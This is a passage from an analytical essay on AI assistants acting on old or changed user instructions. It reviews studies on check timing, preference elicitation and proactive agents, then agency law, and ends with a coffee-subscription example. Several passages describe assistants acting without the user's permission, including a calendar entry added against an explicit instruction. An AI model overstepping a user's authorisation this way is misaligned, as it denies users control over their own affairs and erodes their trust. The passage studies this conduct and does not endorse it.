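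None of the four counts measures how old a permission is or whether the user still wants the result. ConLeash can therefore stop an assistant from going beyond an old instruction, but it would need an additional check to detect that the instruction is out of date.

### When to interrupt a long task

An assistant that checks with its user during a long task also has to choose when to do so. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise existing assistants that ran a task from start to finish and asked for approval only at the end. Seven disliked this. When something had gone wrong, they had to go back through the steps to find the mistake, correct it and have the assistant redo the rest.

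A simplified calculation shows why checks in the middle can save time. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, every step has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, and each check takes the user a minute. If a check finds a mistake, the assistant repeats everything since the previous check. With a check every k steps, the expected time in minutes is

T(k) = (30/k) × (k + 1) / 0.98^k

| Steps between checks | Expected time |
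|---|---|
| 1 | 61 minutes |
| 5 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 40 minutes |
| 30 (only at the end) | 57 minutes |

Checking every step takes even longer than checking only at the end, because the user spends half an hour approving steps that were nearly all correct.

Zhou and colleagues used a more realistic model, based on how their participants dealt with mistakes, to decide where to put the checks. They then asked 48 people to supervise assistants and correct their errors, both with these checks and with approval only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The participants were doing tasks for a study, so they had less at stake than people spending their own money. The study mainly compared these checks with approval at the end, so it doesn't establish how users would rate other schedules, such as checking before every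 payment.

The model is designed to save time while making sure that the task is done correctly. It does not take into account which steps the user has authorised. If the assistant pays a non-refundable deposit at step 12, checks after steps 10 and 15 may be efficient, but the second comes too late for the user to refuse the payment. A consent theorist would put a check before step 12 unless the user had already approved the deposit. An expected-utility maximiser might do the same because of the possible loss, but would skip the check if confident enough that the user would agree.

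### Simulated shoppers with changing preferences

Checking at the right moment helps only if the assistant can find out what the user wants. *ACCORD* (2026) tested this with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, for users simulated by a language model. Each simulated user had several preferences of four kinds:

- unstated, such as a shoe size that the user gives only if asked
- flexible, where the user would be partly satisfied with something else
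- unachievable, such as a colour that is out of stock, where the user names a second choice only after hearing of the problem
- triggered, where the user starts to want something only when the assistant mentions it, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models. The scores below are its averages for each kind of preference with ordinary prompting, where 1 means that it fully satisfied preferences of that kind.

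| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The models usually finished the task but rarely satisfied every preference. The best rate of complete success was 29.1 per cent for shopping and 21 per cent for travel. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, because an assistant can't uncover a wish the user hasn't formed yet by asking about it, and has to show the user what is available instead. In travel, unachievable preferences were about as hard as triggered ones.

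The researchers also prompted the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure of the user's preferences. This made little consistent difference to the stronger models, and some weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama 3.1, for example, finished 95.7 per cent of the travel tasks without this prompt and 22.5 per cent with it.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had more success with a different prompt. It asked models to rate separately their confidence in the next action and their doubt about what the user had requested. If the doubt passed a threshold, the assistant asked a question. An assistant may be unsure which of many similar shirts to pick even when the request is clear, but if it is told only to "find me a shirt", it needs to know the size. On a set of household tasks, half of which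 lacked necessary details, this method scored 36 per cent higher than the better of two earlier methods on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise.

The two results are compatible because an assistant may ask a sensible question and still buy the wrong thing. Matsnev's measure rewards asking at the right time, while *ACCORD*'s scores depend on whether the user ends up with what they wanted.

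*ACCORD* is better evidence about discovering preferences than about preference change in the sense used here. Someone who learns about carbon-fibre plates and then wants them may be applying an old wish for speed to new information. All the changes happen within a single task, so the test does not cover a user who no longer wants what they asked for last year. The simulated users follow a script, and real people may be vaguer or more contradictory. The models were about a year old at the time of the study, and newer ones might do better.

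The scores are based on the expected-utility standard, without any argument for it. An assistant that buys the right shoes on a lucky guess gets full marks, even if the user would have wanted to approve the purchase.

### Asking first or acting first

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 30 students and professionals read accounts of an assistant's work over several days. In one, a user who takes language classes tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On the second day, the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On the fourth, it adds a session without asking and tells the user afterwards. Both sessions are useful, and neither conflicts with anything else on the calendar.

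When the work was equally good, participants chose the assistant that followed the user's preference about whether to ask or act in 88.3 per cent of comparisons. On a five-point scale, their trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an assistant went against that preference, and rose by only 1.27 when it followed the preference again. In one sequence, the assistant followed the preference, went against it, then followed it again. Average trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the assistant's last action as highly appropriate.

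These participants evidently cared about more than results. This gives some support to the consent standard, but an expected-utility maximiser can also accept it by counting lost trust as a bad result of acting without permission. In the language-class example, the user had explicitly told the assistant to ask, so the finding is about breaking an instruction, as in the case of the stable owner who wanted no more horses. It is weaker evidence about a user who, like Mara in case A, has said nothing. The participants were also judging someone else's assistant from a written description, and all of them were familiar with such systems.

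Participants were much more willing to accept help that they could review later. Correct work that competed with what the user was doing was accepted in 26.7 per cent of responses, but 97.8 per cent accepted work done while the user was away, even if it needed correcting in the morning. An assistant can often prepare something that it doesn't have permission to carry out. For example, it can draft an email overnight and leave it unsent, much as Mara's agent could draw up a contract for her to sign or reject.

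In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues tested nine AI models with simulated users who had different preferences about when an assistant should act alone. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference in 52.4 per cent of cases, and the others in 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers also had language models rate how much a user would trust each assistant. These ratings depended mostly on the quality of the work, correlating with the quality scores at 0.70. The scores for respecting the user's preference correlated with quality at only 0.34. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings might teach it that good results excuse acting without permission.

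### Applying agency law to software

A human agent who sells without authority has broken a duty and may have to pay for the loss. American law does not treat software this way. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no human reviewed it.

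On this approach, Mara's software could bind her to a sale without anyone asking whether it had actual authority. This is convenient for buyers, who can't inspect her settings, but it protects Mara less well. The Restatement's tests were designed for people who interpret instructions, and a modern assistant interprets instructions far more than a vending machine does.

Some lawyers therefore borrow from agency law without claiming that software is legally an agent. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses it to identify familiar problems. The assistant has information the user lacks, exercises discretion, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass work to other systems. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work as well on systems that act very quickly and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

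Fiduciary law requires loyalty from those who manage other people's affairs. If it applied to AI assistants, the duty would have to fall on a company, because the assistant owns nothing and cannot pay compensation. But the company may have interests of its own. Jenkins and colleagues note that advertisers, platforms and developers can shape an assistant's behaviour through default settings or commercial deals. A human agent who took a commission from the seller would have to disclose it and get the principal's consent, and lawyers could reasonably demand the same from a company whose assistant favours its partners' shops.

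A more basic objection is that software can't hold the reasonable belief that actual authority requires, so it can never have actual authority, however clear its instructions are.

In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a general way to avoid such problems by judging AI systems against objective standards of conduct instead of looking for intentions. A court could ask what a reasonable agent with the assistant's information would have concluded about the user's wishes. The assistant would not have to actually hold that belief, a requirement that stopped Anne, the photographer's manager, from releasing Pat's claims. A court could instead use the assistant's recorded estimate of what the user wanted as a substitute for actual belief. But the estimate may have had little to do with why the assistant acted, and Matsnev points to evidence that AI agents tend to be overconfident.

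Looking for the belief in someone else would not help either. The company has probably never thought about this user's wishes, and the user, who knows them best, is not the one acting. Lawyers may do better to decide who should bear the loss when the assistant acts on evidence that would not have justified a human agent in acting, instead of asking whether the assistant had authority.

European law has begun to allocate some of these losses, but it assigns duties to particular roles, such as the provider of an AI system or the business that deploys it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that these roles are hard to apply when one task passes through a model, a shop's software and several other services. The revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software can count as a product, so an injured person need not prove fault. But it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost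 data, so it would not help someone whose assistant bought something they didn't want.

### A standing order for coffee

Fourteen months ago, Owen told his AI assistant to order a box of coffee beans every month. Compared with ordering nothing, a box is worth +6 to him if he wants it and −4 if he does not, because he then has to send it back. A question from the assistant is worth −0.5 to him.

If the assistant puts the chance that Owen wants the next box at 0.9, ordering it has an expected utility of 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. Asking first is worth 5.4 − 0.5 = 4.9, so a maximiser orders without asking. But if one answer would settle the next six orders, asking is worth 32.4 − 0.5 = 31.9, compared with 30 for placing all six without asking. Even a fairly confident maximiser should therefore check a standing order occasionally, because a mistake could be repeated with each order. Under the consent standard,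 the assistant may continue because Owen gave permission and has not withdrawn it, unless the permission had an expiry date.

One evening Owen asks the assistant for advice on giving up caffeine, then boards a long flight. The next order closes before he lands. The assistant now estimates a 0.3 chance that he wants the usual beans, a 0.6 chance that he would prefer decaffeinated ones, and a 0.1 chance that he wants neither.

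| | Usual beans | Decaffeinated beans | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Consent standard | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted, unless his instruction is an order that still stands |
| Agency law | No authority, because the assistant has reason to doubt that he wants them | No authority, because he has said nothing about buying them | Permitted |

The maximiser orders decaffeinated beans. The consent standard looks foolish because it permits only the beans that Owen probably no longer wants. A consent theorist can avoid this by finding an unspoken condition in Owen's instruction, that he still drinks ordinary coffee. His question about caffeine alerted the assistant to that condition, so it should order nothing, as under agency law. This leaves Owen worse off by an expected 2, which is not much for a box of coffee. If the standing order were for a medicine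 he depended on, missing a delivery might be dangerous, and the assistant would need clearer evidence before it stopped ordering.

If Owen could answer, the assistant should ask under both standards, since asking is worth 5.4 − 0.5 = 4.9. The standards give different results again if the assistant has read enough of his messages to put the chance that he wants decaffeinated beans at 0.95 and the chance that he wants neither at 0.05. Switching without asking is then worth 5.7 − 0.2 = 5.5, and asking is worth 5.7 − 0.5 = 5.2. The maximiser changes the order, and Owen finds out when the box arrives. Under the consent standard, the assistant still has to ask.

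The assistant could send a message a few days before each order: "Your usual beans ship on Thursday. Reply to skip or change them." If Owen reads such messages, his silence is evidence that he still wants the beans, and his permission to order them stands. His silence would not count as permission to switch to decaffeinated beans unless the message had proposed the switch and he had agreed to treat silence as approval. If he receives a similar message about every subscription he has, he will probably stop reading them, and his silence will no longer be much evidence of what he wants.

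Suppose Owen does reply, and tells the assistant to stop. The assistant passes this on to the shop's ordering system, which has already queued the next box of coffee and sends it anyway. On an agency-law view, the assistant's authority ended when Owen replied, because it then had notice. But the shop can say that it relied on an order that was valid when it arrived. Owen still has to send the box back, even though he clearly withdrew his consent.
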